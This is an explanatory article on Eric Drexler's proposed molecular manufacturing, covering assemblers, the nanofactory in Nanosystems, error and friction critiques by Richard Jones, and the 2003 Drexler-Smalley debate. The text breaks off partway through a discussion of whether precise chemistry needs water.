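# Eric Drexler's molecular manufacturing and his debate with Richard Smalley over whether it is possible

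## What did Drexler propose, and how has his proposal changed since 1986?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which machines tens to hundreds of nanometres across would build products to atomic specification by guiding reactive molecules into place. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a few atoms. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the idea in 1981, popularized it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He later called it atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built such a system, and Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate, argued that it was impossible. The two men debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Some of the confusion in their debate arose because Drexler had by then proposed more than one kind of machine.

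### Bonds, heat and the machinery of cells

Atoms join into molecules through chemical bonds, which in the cases relevant here mostly involve sharing electrons. Most molecules keep their existing bonds, but a reactive molecule readily breaks them or forms new ones, for instance because one of its atoms has an unpaired electron. When a reactive molecule is pressed against another molecule at the right spot and angle, with enough energy, a new bond forms.

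Chemists can't choose where molecules react in a flask, because thermal motion, which we feel as heat, throws them together at random. Typical atoms at ordinary temperatures move at over 100 metres per second, as Drexler notes in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), an anniversary edition that also reprints his 1981 paper. Chemists cope by picking ingredients that react only in the way they want, which gets hard with large molecules. If a molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, for example, stirring in a reagent will seldom replace only the one the chemist wants to replace.

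Drexler proposes positional control, in which a machine determines which atoms react by where it holds the molecules. Making or breaking bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis.

Cells already do something close to what Drexler proposes. An enzyme is a protein that holds smaller molecules together so that a bond forms, and a fast one can process almost a million molecules a second. A ribosome is a larger machine, built of protein and RNA. It links amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, and the finished chain folds into a protein. So programmable molecular machines exist, and they work in warm water while other molecules jostle them. But a ribosome handles only amino acids and adds them only to the end of a chain, and Drexler wants machines without either restriction.

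### From Feynman's small lathes to designed proteins

The physicist Richard Feynman had raised the subject in a 1959 talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He imagined remote-controlled hands that make a set of hands a quarter their size, which in turn make a smaller set, and so on until a billion tiny lathes are drilling and stamping parts. He also asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, within the limits of chemical stability. He hadn't worked out a method for arranging atoms, and one problem he foresaw was that very small parts stick to each other through weak attractions between molecules.

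In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler proposed building machines up from molecules instead of machining ever smaller parts. Machining runs into limits at small scales because matter is made of discrete atoms, whereas biochemistry starts with atoms in known places. His plan was to design new proteins, build machines out of them, and then use those machines to build tougher ones from another material.

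The first step looked unpromising because in 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler replied that an engineer doesn't need to. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a chain of 1,000 has some 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, there would still be about 10<sup>600</sup> usable designs, and an engineer could choose any of them instead of being limited, as a biologist is, to the proteins that evolved. This is a good argument that usable designs exist, but finding them turned out to be the hard part.

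For the second step, Drexler listed natural structures that could serve as machine parts. Collagen can serve as cable, the rotary structure that spins a bacterium's tail as a motor, a single chemical bond as a bearing, and an enzyme's binding site as a clamp. Machines made of such parts would position reactive groups with atomic precision, but they would be soft, wet and easily damaged by heat. In the third step, they would therefore build a second generation of machines from compact solids with strong bonds running in every direction. These machines could work at low pressure or extreme temperatures, with molecules too reactive to survive in water.

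Heat would still cause mistakes. Drexler observed that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10<sup>11</sup> units, and he reasoned that when a process inspects its own output, the final error rate is roughly the raw error rate times the share of faults that inspection misses. A machine that misplaces one part in 10,000 and overlooks one fault in 10,000 would leave about one fault in 100 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the DNA comparison is weaker than it seems. Copying DNA means repeating a few closely related reactions against a template, with proofreading refined by a very long period of evolution. We can't infer from its accuracy how well an artificial arm could check a growing crystal. Drexler was open about the fact that he was arguing by analogy with existing systems and had no detailed design to offer.

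### Assemblers, abundance and grey goo

*Engines of Creation* brought the idea to the public, along with the word "nanotechnology", which the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had coined in 1974 for very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review. The book's central device is the assembler, which Drexler described as a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the arm, a device reads instructions from a molecular tape. Conveyors bring in fuel and building material, and the arm swaps molecular tools at its tip and adds atoms, singly or in groups, to a workpiece in front.

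The arm can work quickly because it is short. An arm fifty million times shorter can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, so a million operations a second is slow by that standard. With more arms, a simple computer, chemical plumbing and a generous allowance for error, the whole device would contain perhaps a billion atoms. Handling a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

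If each copy also makes copies, ten hours yields over 68 billion replicators, compared with 36 if only the original replicator makes them. With unlimited raw material, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, but they would run out of material long before then.

Drexler's promises depend on that doubling. His main example is a rocket engine grown in a vat. Assemblers would flow in as a milky fluid, lock together into an engine-shaped scaffold, build the engine out of diamond fibre and sapphire, and float away. The job would take under a day, and the engine would have over 90 per cent less mass than a metal one. He also expected cheap spaceflight, machines that repair cells, and computers the size of bacteria.

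Drexler also warned that replicators tough enough to live in the open could out-compete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem. In the same chapter, he gave more space to a less exotic worry that far fewer people remember: a government with assemblers could produce vast quantities of weapons almost overnight.

Drexler wrote, under the heading "Universal Assemblers", that assemblers would let us build almost anything that natural law allows to exist. He also wrote that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". He pointed to this line in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), notes of an interview by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, where he complained that critics, including Smalley, had attacked an impossible, fully universal device that he never proposed. He is right about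 the wording, but a reader could understandably have taken the stronger claim from that chapter.

### Why the replicators gave way to a factory

By 1992 Drexler had replaced the swarm with a nanofactory, which *Nanosystems* describes as a fixed installation where rows of nanoscale machines make small parts and larger machines join the parts together. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, gives the output of his design as about a kilogram of product in about an hour.

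Drexler came to regard free-moving replicators as needlessly complex and inefficient, because each one has to carry its own computer, instructions, chemical processing and arms. A machine fixed in place in a factory can do one operation on one kind of molecule and pass the result along, and the factory is versatile because it contains many such specialized machines. Part of this idea dates from 1986, when he compared building with single atoms to gluing a house together from grains of sand and suggested making bricks first.

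The two books also differ in what they try to prove. *Engines*, Drexler told Open Philanthropy, estimates the limits of what is possible, including anything that could be made by machines built by machines built by machines that we could make today. *Nanosystems* applies a more conservative standard to a narrower set of materials and products. A refutation of *Engines* would therefore not necessarily refute *Nanosystems*. Drexler's defenders less often mention that the nanofactory could be sound and still lend little support to cell-repair machines or spaceships grown from seed.

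The public still associated Drexler's proposal with swarms of self-replicating machines. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe exponential manufacturing" to show that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without such machines. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway replicators had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from research paths and strategic competition.

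The title says "exponential" because a nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory. In 2015 Drexler estimated that this would take about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling, which is the same figure he gave for the replicator in 1986. The factory cannot move around or gather its own raw materials, so it would not start replicating out of control by accident. Deliberate misuse remains a risk. Drexler suggested building factories restricted to a narrow range of safe products and widening the range carefully. However, if assemblers are possible at all, someone could presumably still build the old replicators on purpose.

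### *Radical Abundance* and the route through water

*Radical Abundance* (2013) restated the case for general readers. Much of the book relies on a contrast between science and engineering that Drexler had first drawn in *Engines*. Scientists want a general theory that is exactly right, while engineers want a design that works. To build a bridge that stays up, an engineer doesn't need to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would snap it, as long as the first is safely below the second. With enough margin, one can trust a design that nobody can yet build, such as Leonardo da Vinci's gears and ball bearings, which were sound centuries before anyone could make them.

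Drexler pointed out that Leonardo's flying machines would not have worked because Leonardo had no aerodynamics. The question is whether molecular manufacturing resembles those machines or designs based on known science. Drexler answers that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. That is true, but a safety margin only helps when the designer has thought of every way the device can fail, and molecules brought close together may react in several ways.

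Drexler also complained that "nanotechnology" had come to mean fine particles, coatings and other nanomaterials. He had said in 2006 that researchers found interest in their existing work multiplied when they relabelled it, that the United States put billions into a National Nanotechnology Initiative from 2001, and that the initiative's organisers, embarrassed by tales of ravenous nanobots, excluded molecular manufacturing. Drexler was aggrieved and was describing other people's motives, but the word's meaning had clearly shifted. Rudy Baum, who had introduced the 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reviewed the book unfavourably there and found "magical thinking" in it.

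An appendix to *Radical Abundance* describes a route from present techniques to the factory, and the 2015 interview summarizes it. The route starts with a sort of 3D printer made of self-assembled biological molecules, working in water. Motors controlled by light would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would strip protective chemical groups from chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the water would then attach there without the head picking them up. This printer would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, since thermal motion would shake it, but it could build stiffer successors. In these, a mechanism would control where a molecule goes, and random motion would turn it the right way round. Designers would then reduce the water as convenient, until the work took place in a dry factory using hard materials.

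Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft systems are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, while hard systems are simple to design but cannot yet be made. His proposed route goes from soft systems to hard ones. According to the notes of the conversation, he had not written extensively about the change from wet to dry systems, though this is the step where existing biology offers the least guidance.

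### What AI protein design has changed

For four decades the plan was stuck near its beginning. In a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler looks back on "40 years of disappointing progress" and argues that deep learning has now removed the obstacle. He names AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and the generative models that propose new ones. (In 2006 he had been sunnier, writing that designing and making a new protein had become a task of weeks.)

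Drexler writes that the chain of developments still to come "remains long". It runs through the engineering of whole protein systems and then several further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage and how fast the work goes to depend on AI. He tells readers that they can largely set the subject aside for now, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research point the same way.

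Protein design has advanced but still falls short of what Drexler proposed. Generative models now design new proteins to bind to a chosen target, and laboratory tests have confirmed that some of them do.

In the terms of the 1981 parts list, a protein that binds a target is a clamp. It drifts into its target and holds on because the two surfaces match. A positioning machine must carry a reactive group, move it to a specified location on command, keep it steady against thermal motion while the bond forms, then let go and repeat the process elsewhere. That takes motors, a frame and a control system as well as clamps, all fitted together and stiff enough for the job. Better binding proteins help because they can fix components to a frame at known places, a use Drexler listed in 2006.

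### The forecasts

In 1986 Drexler wrote that assemblers and their consequences would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", which means between 1996 and 2036. Forty years later, no one has built an assembler. The prediction could still come true, but that would require completing what Drexler himself calls a long chain of inventions by 2036.

Drexler was more specific in a 1993 forecast for *Wired* magazine, which is in Elon University's collection of predictions. He predicted that devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, with a million supercomputers of the day fitting in a pocket. The forecast was wrong. In 2015 manufacturers were still patterning silicon with light, and their transistors were much larger than small molecules.

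By January 2015 Drexler had grown more cautious. He told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories in the next ten years, and none appeared. He added that a well-organised, focused effort might possibly build them in that time. By this he meant a systems-engineering project across several disciplines, which small specialist laboratories aren't set up to run. The absence of nanofactories counts against this second claim only if someone ran such a project.

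## How would the factory in Nanosystems work, and where are its calculations disputed?

*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. In it he assembled analytical tools for modelling machines with nanometre-sized moving parts, then used them to design computers and factories. The book opens with a list of capabilities he considered physically possible and practical to achieve, which *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces. Drexler's machines would place reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. Each machine would carry out over a million operations a second, and together they would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

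Drexler did not claim to know how to build these machines. His method, which he named theoretical applied science, is to specify a machine, work out from known physics how it would behave, and show that it breaks no physical law. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* defends this reasoning by comparing it to the history of computers. The basic ideas of the electrical relay and the stored program were known by the 1820s and a few years later, respectively, but relay computers came much later because nobody had a good theory of computation. The comparison somewhat overstates Drexler's case, because engineers were using relays in telegraphs long before anyone built a computer from them, while nobody had made a diamondoid gear by 1992.

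### From feedstock to finished product

The factory's raw material is a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting rotors in the factory wall pick out the useful ones. A rotor is a wheel with pockets round its rim, and each pocket fits one kind of molecule, much as an enzyme's binding site does. The pocket picks up a molecule from the solution, carries it round to the dry interior and releases it. Pockets sometimes bind the wrong molecule, so *Nanosystems* places the rotors in series, with each stage purifying the output of the last. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who has developed many of Drexler's ideas, describes a rotor in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that turns about 86,000 times and passes a million small molecules each second.

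The factory next has to activate its feedstock molecules, because molecules that are stable in solution are too unreactive to build with. In Drexler's simplest design, each feedstock molecule has a dormant reactive group at one end and a handle of several dozen atoms at the other. Machinery grips the handle and forces the dormant end through a reaction that makes it highly reactive. In water, the activated end would be useless because it would react with the first molecule it touched, but inside the factory there is nothing for it to react with except the workpiece.

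The factory then applies the charged tools to workpieces in one of two ways. Mills make the parts needed in huge numbers, using belts to carry the tools and workpieces and rollers to press them together the same way every time. Programmable arms make the unusual parts. Each arm is about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide and contains about four million atoms, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas wrote with Ralph Merkle, another of Drexler's collaborators. After a tool delivers its load, the machinery takes it away and recharges it.

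Building anything large this way takes many machines. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix calculates that one fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need over a billion years to make a gram of product. Drexler's solution is to join parts in stages, which he calls convergent assembly. The mills make blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and a micrometre across (a micrometre is 1,000 nanometres). Arms join these into bigger blocks, and larger, slower arms then join those. If robots built a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, it would take ten such levels to get from molecules to the car.

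The arms needed to place a kilogram of carbon in an hour, one atom at a time, would weigh only about three grams in total. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, so the factory would need about 14 million billion arms, each placing a million atoms a second. Each arm, with its supports, contains around ten million atoms. The rest of the factory would have to supply, power, cool and coordinate the arms.

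### Insert, twist, pull

The caption to a drawing in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) describes how a tool would deposit carbon on a workpiece.

The tool carries a vinylidenecarbene. Carbon normally forms four bonds, but the end carbon of a carbene has formed only two and has a spare pair of electrons, so it reacts with almost anything. Here both bonds go to the same neighbour, forming a double bond that links the end carbon to the rest of the tool. The target on the workpiece is a strained alkene, a pair of double-bonded carbon atoms that the surrounding structure forces out of their preferred shape. The arm pushes the carbene into this pair. The end carbon bonds to both atoms, and the strain makes the reaction easier. Drexler describes the path as barrier-free, meaning that the reaction needs no extra thermal energy to proceed.

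The carbon is now bonded to both the tool and the workpiece, so the arm has to detach the tool. The double bond between the tool and the carbon consists of a sigma bond, which lies along the line between the two atoms, and a pi bond, which comes from electron clouds that overlap on either side of that line. The clouds overlap only while they point the same way, so twisting the tool by 90 degrees breaks the pi bond. The arm then pulls, and the remaining sigma bond should break before the two bonds that hold the carbon to the workpiece.

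The design makes good use of positional control, since a chemist working with a flask cannot grip one end of a chosen bond and turn it. But after the pull, both the tool and the new carbon are highly reactive because they have unpaired electrons, and the next step has to deal with the carbon before it bonds to a neighbour in an unplanned way.

### How far heat moves the tool

Even a perfectly aimed arm shakes, because its atoms are warm. Drexler treats the arm as a spring. If its stiffness is *k*<sub>s</sub>, in newtons of force per metre of displacement, then pushing the tip sideways by a distance *x* stores an energy of

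*E* = ½ *k*<sub>s</sub>*x*²

At temperature *T*, the chance of finding the arm with energy *E* is proportional to e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Putting in the energy of the spring gives

*P*(*x*) ∝ e<sup>−*k*<sub>s</sub>*x*²/2*kT*</sup>

This is a bell curve. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has the form e<sup>−*x*²/2σ²</sup>, and matching the two expressions gives

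σ² = *kT*/*k*<sub>s</sub>

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, *kT* is 4.14 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore has a σ of about 0.02 nanometres. A miss of 0.1 nanometres, slightly less than the diameter of an atom, is nearly five standard deviations, and its odds along one axis are about one in a million. Doubling the stiffness to 20 newtons per metre reduces σ only to 0.014 nanometres, but it reduces the odds of the same miss to about four in a trillion. Drexler's arms are short and thick because added stiffness makes errors so much rarer.

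The tool at the end of the arm also bends, and stiffening the arm doesn't prevent this. Drexler estimated that one long, thin tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a surface has a sideways stiffness of about 6 newtons per metre at its tip. By the same formula, the tip would be off by at least 0.1 nanometres about once in 7,000 tries. He suggested bracing the tool's base.

The formula also gives the odds of a miss at a single instant, and a reaction takes longer than that. Drexler wrote in the 2003 debate that positional control makes reactants collide over a trillion times a second in the right alignment, which helps the intended reaction. But a tool that stays in place for a microsecond also has a million or more chances to stray, so a miss with odds of one in a million at any instant will quite likely happen during the step. Whether the miss does harm depends on how readily the tool reacts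 during its very brief time at the wrong spot. A separate chapter of *Nanosystems* covers this and models how the energy landscape changes as the reactants meet.

A larger omission is that the positional formula doesn't account for the wrong reaction happening in the right place. The tool might pull an atom off the workpiece instead of adding one, bond in an unintended way, or cause the surface to rearrange. These errors depend on the chemistry of each tool and surface.

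### Speed and acceptable errors

Short distances let the factory's belts deliver parts quickly, just as they made the arm of the 1986 assembler fast. A belt moving at 10 centimetres per second, far below walking pace, with parts 1 nanometre apart would deliver 100 million parts a second (0.1 metres per second divided by 10<sup>−9</sup> metres). With the parts a metre apart, the same belt would deliver one every ten seconds. If speeds stay the same, shrinking a machine a million times also raises its output relative to its own mass a million times. Drexler's target of about a million reactions a second per device is well below the belt's capacity, which leaves time for the chemistry.

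The acceptable error rate depends on the size of what the machine is building. *Nanosystems* includes a minimal assembler, a much simpler machine that could come before the full factory. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it has about 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts in a box 100 nanometres on a side. Pressure pulses in the surrounding liquid would power and control it. At about 200 operations a second, the assembler could build something as complex as itself in roughly a day. Drexler allowed it one error in 10<sup>8</sup> operations. If each atom takes one operation, about one copy in five or six would contain a fault, which is tolerable if the faulty copies can be thrown away. Freitas and Merkle also noticed that Drexler gave no way to separate the copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's clean interior.

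Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations. A cube of diamond a micrometre across has about 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> atoms. It would contain nearly 2,000 faults at the minimal assembler's error rate, but at the mature rate only about one cube in 6,000 would have any. The mature rate is 10,000 times lower than the error rate for DNA copying that Drexler cited in 1981. It would also be hard to verify, since one arm doing a million operations a second would take about 30 years to reach its first expected error.

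### What the "minimal toolset" adds

*Nanosystems* examines sample reactions and several strategies for building diamond. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) sought a complete set of reactions. Their calculations cover 65 reaction sequences that, according to *Mechanosynthetic build sequences*, could build both the repeating unit of diamond and new copies of the tools. One difficulty was that carbon atoms kept closing into five-membered rings, which do not belong in diamond. Their later patent, *Positional diamondoid mechanosynthesis* (2012), extends the list of products to graphite, nanotubes and fullerenes.

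A set of tools that can reproduce itself is an advance on isolated examples, because a factory that can't make its own tools would depend on chemists to supply them. The calculations also address the chemistry that the positional formula leaves out. But they cover only small clusters of atoms at the point of reaction, and a factory also needs gears, bearings and motors. In 2024 Rintamaki could find no published experiment that followed directly from the paper.

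### Richard Jones and the rest of the machine

The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, is probably the most careful critic of *Nanosystems*. In a 2004 blog post, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he called the book carefully written, with no obvious errors, but objected that many vital mechanisms were still "black boxes". About a year later, in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he turned this objection into a list of research questions. In *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* (2009), he answered a reply from Freitas and Merkle.

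Jones accepts Drexler's way of calculating thermal motion but objects that Drexler applied it only to the tip of an arm, a very simple machine. In a gearbox, many parts have to mesh while they and their mountings flex, though simulations usually hold the mountings fixed. An ordinary workshop can machine a one-inch piece to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same relative tolerance in a part 10 nanometres wide would be 0.001 nanometres, a twentieth of the σ calculated above. Phoenix replied that molecular parts can work with looser tolerances because they flex without wearing out, so a designer could make an axle slightly too big for its sleeve. Jones answered that the force between two surfaces rises steeply as they press together, and friction rises with it.

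Rintamaki says that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with Jones's worries about positional uncertainty. That is fair for the arm, but Jones had already conceded that point. Simulating a whole mechanism at room temperature, with its mountings free to shake, could settle much of the rest. Drexler's electric motor needs the same kind of simulation. Charge has to cross a gap in the motor by quantum tunnelling, and the current depends exponentially on the gap's width, so a small wobble can change the current a great deal. But someone would first have to specify the motor atom by atom, which the book doesn't do.

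Jones also doubts that the parts would keep their shape. A part a few nanometres across is mostly surface, and surface atoms, which lack neighbours on one side, often shift into a new arrangement, a change called reconstruction. Jones cites quantum simulations by Raty and colleagues in which diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across reconstructed spontaneously at low temperature. Freitas and Merkle replied that most nanodiamonds do not turn to graphite if their spare bonds are capped, for instance with hydrogen. Adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice capped with hydrogen, supports their reply, since it survives melting at about 270 °C. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist and another sceptic, commented under Jones's 2004 post that Drexler had made a very good choice in hydrogen-capped diamond, because few other surfaces keep the arrangement found inside the crystal.

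The supporters have the stronger argument for compact, fully capped pieces of diamond. It is less clear who is right about gears and rotors with strained bonds, or about half-built parts with some bonds still uncapped. Supporters pointed Jones to calculations by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues at the company Zyvex on placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. He welcomed them but said they did not show whether the finished parts, or the intermediate stages, would be stable. Researchers can use quantum chemistry to check this one part at a time.

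Friction is harder to estimate. Jones compared the estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations of sliding diamond surfaces that Harrison and colleagues published in 1992, and found Drexler's figures much too low. Because the machines would have a large internal surface area and run at high power, even modest friction could heat them enough to make unstable parts rearrange. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces Drexler's work on friction back as early as 1987, when he analyzed how a bearing's symmetry affects static friction. If the atomic bumps on two surfaces have mismatched spacings, the pushes and pulls nearly cancel and the surfaces slide easily. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that experimenters had since observed this effect, called superlubricity.

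Jones replied that superlubricity depends on rigid surfaces, and that a part a few nanometres across, even one made of diamond, is rather floppy at room temperature. The moving machine can then lose energy to random vibration, which is heat. Simulations should be able to measure this loss, but they have to model the parts moving at realistic speeds. An early simulation ran one of Drexler and Merkle's gears at about 1,000 times its design speed because 1990s computers could not simulate slower motion for long enough. Simulated forces between atoms are also approximate, so experiments on real surfaces would have to confirm the results.

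These disputes rest on a disagreement about what cells prove. Jones agrees with Drexler that they prove nanoscale machines are possible. But the machines in cells are soft and use thermal motion, which delivers their parts, helps them change shape and drives their motors. When Freitas and Merkle said that diamondoid motors don't need thermal noise, Jones agreed and added that noise would probably harm them. Drexler had already answered the comparison with cells in the 2003 debate, saying that his approach is "fundamentally mechanical, not biological". This answer works quite well for a sealed factory. Evolution had to start from soft molecules in water and improve them in small steps, so its results are little evidence of what is possible in a dry box. The answer is weaker for Freitas's medical robots, which would have to work in blood.

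Even a sealed factory has to take in molecules from a liquid. Jones notes that it must keep out water and oxygen as it does so, whereas a computer chip can stay sealed because only electrical signals go in and out. Cells have selective pumps, but he argues that these work because they are flexible, and they make mistakes. He asked for a rigid valve that keeps out contaminants with 100 per cent efficiency, then told a commenter that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation. Drexler's design doesn't require perfection. The minimal assembler is filled with helium, and if fewer than one molecule in a billion is an impurity, the chance of finding even one inside is below one in ten. Sacrificial surfaces would capture many of those that did get in. A calculation could show whether a particular rigid pocket is selective enough, but finding out how soon it clogs would require an experiment.

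Whether stiff machines are more promising than soft ones depends on what else engineers learn to make in the meantime, so calculation cannot settle it. Jones wrote in 2009 that none of his objections proved physical impossibility. He had earlier compared his six challenges to a referee's report that rejected a $50 million research programme but recommended $2 million for preliminary studies. *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later pointed to an interview with Jones and to the lack of substantial effort on these questions since 2008.

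## What did Smalley object, and how well did each man answer the other?

Jones asked Drexler's supporters for missing details, but Richard Smalley thought no amount of detail would help. He argued that a machine can't do precise chemistry by pushing molecules together. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was also a leading advocate of US government funding for nanotechnology. In the exchange that Baum introduced, he told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him in the field.

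### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley was already making both of his best-known objections in 1997, when he gave the keynote speech at a Foresight Institute conference. He explained them to the journalist David Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He argued that a robot that builds with atoms needs fingers smaller than the atoms and must be able to let go of them. But the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat and would stick to the atoms they were moving.

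Smalley also explained why the robot would need so many fingers. A reaction usually involves 10 or 20 atoms near the site, and each atom can move in three directions. With 20 atoms, the robot would have to control 60 separate motions.

Smalley's conclusion in 1997 was fairly mild. If the finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at its end, he told Pescovitz, "then I think you can do it". Forrest Bishop (1997), in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, quoted Smalley as saying that Drexler's robot assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre. His objection concerned the cubic nanometre where the reaction happens.

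By September 2001 Smalley had dropped these concessions. According to the subtitle of his *Scientific American* article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Drexler's robots will "never" arrive. Hal Finney (2001) copied a passage from the article to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. In it, Smalley argues that the electrons holding atoms together respond to the exact position of every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom must control its neighbours as well. Smalley supposed that this would take an arm for each atom, and a space one nanometre across can't hold that many arms. The atoms of the arm would also cling to the atom it was carrying, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right spot.

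The article also includes a calculation about speed, which Otávio Bueno reproduces in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004). One assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of product. If each assembler had a billion atoms and copied itself every second, there would be a billion billion of them after a minute. Drexler and seven colleagues objected in a rebuttal later in 2001 that *Nanosystems* assumes a rate a thousand times lower and that diamondoid machines running at Smalley's rate would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. They were right about the rate, but correcting it changes little, because the same 60 doublings would take about 17 hours and the argument about fingers doesn't depend on speed.

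### How many fingers does a reaction need?

Freitas and Merkle, who helped write the rebuttal, make the same case in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions involve only two molecules, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on the tip of a single arm. The experimenters Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a fine tip across a surface. If small molecules proved too awkward to handle, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms, and the arms would only have to join them.

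This doesn't fully answer Smalley's point. Freitas and Merkle were counting the molecules that have to meet, but Smalley was counting the atoms that have to move, and two molecules can easily bring 20 atoms to the site. Drexler supplied the missing step in December 2003, when he explained that the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so fingers don't need to hold them. Similarly, someone pushing a plug into a socket grips only the body of the plug, because the plastic holds the pins in place.

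The sticky-fingers objection fails as a general law too. Smalley wrote that release would "often" be impossible and then called the problem fundamental, but if it is only often impossible, some reactions would still work. Freitas and Merkle cite the ribosome as a counterexample, since it adds an amino acid to a chain and lets go. An artificial tool can let go if its bond to the load breaks more easily than the load's new bonds to the workpiece. Drexler's twist-and-pull sequence for depositing carbon is meant to meet this condition, but a designer would have to meet it again for every other tool.

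Drexler called the fingers a straw man in an open letter of April 2003, which he also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms. He was right that none of his designs has a finger for every atom. But Smalley's picture had some basis, since the arm in *Engines* could add single atoms, and the sympathetic account in MIT Technology Review describes molecular "arms" and "hands" that add atoms to a surface and withdraw them.

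Smalley promised a reply within weeks. When none had come by July, Drexler sent a second letter, *Toward closure* (2003), which defended "atom-by-atom control" and explained that this meant control over where each atom ends up in the product. He also suggested that Smalley had changed sides, because Smalley had recently said that the ultimate nanotechnology builds "one atom at a time". This suggestion was weak. Smalley had used the same phrase in a 2000 essay, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, where he also called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", so he evidently didn't mean building with robot arms.

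### Does precise chemistry need water?

*Chemical & Engineering News* reprinted Drexler's April letter on 1 December 2003, followed by a reply from Smalley, a second letter from Drexler and a closing letter from Smalley. Drexler first argues that Smalley's objection applies to machines with fingers on individual atoms, and that the proposed machines have no such fingers. If both points are right, the objection does not apply to the proposed machines, but this does not show that they would work.

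Smalley apologized for any offence and welcomed Drexler's agreement that the fingers were impossible. He then said that molecules would need even more fingers than atoms do, which overlooks the bonds inside the molecules. His better argument brings back the enzyme he had mentioned in 1997. Over his two letters it goes like this:

1. If an arm merely pushes two molecules together, they will usually react in the wrong way.
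2. To get the right reaction, the arm needs a tool very much like an enzyme, with many atoms arranged around the site to guide the reactants.
3. Such a tool needs a liquid, and for known enzymes the liquid is water.
4. A machine that works in water can't make things that are unstable in water, and biology has never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, or titanium.

A wet assembler could therefore make little beyond what living things already make, and a dry one would depend on chemistry that, in Smalley's words, "has eluded us for centuries". Bueno calls this Smalley's dilemma.

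Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither have nor need fingers. He was only making a comparison, but Smalley thought he had conceded that assemblers would contain enzymes, and asked whether each nanobot had a living cell inside to make them. Bueno reads Drexler's sentence as Smalley did.

Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was out of date. Zaks and Klibanov reported in *Science* in 1984 that enzymes can work in organic solvents. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites their paper against him and adds that some enzymes, such as lipase, can act on vapours with no liquid present. Foresight was hardly neutral, but chemists do use enzymes in solvents, partly because water causes unwanted side reactions. These enzymes still have to be folded proteins, they often keep a little bound water, and they don't make steel. So the research shows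 that some enzymes can work without liquid water, but not that a dry tool could build diamond.

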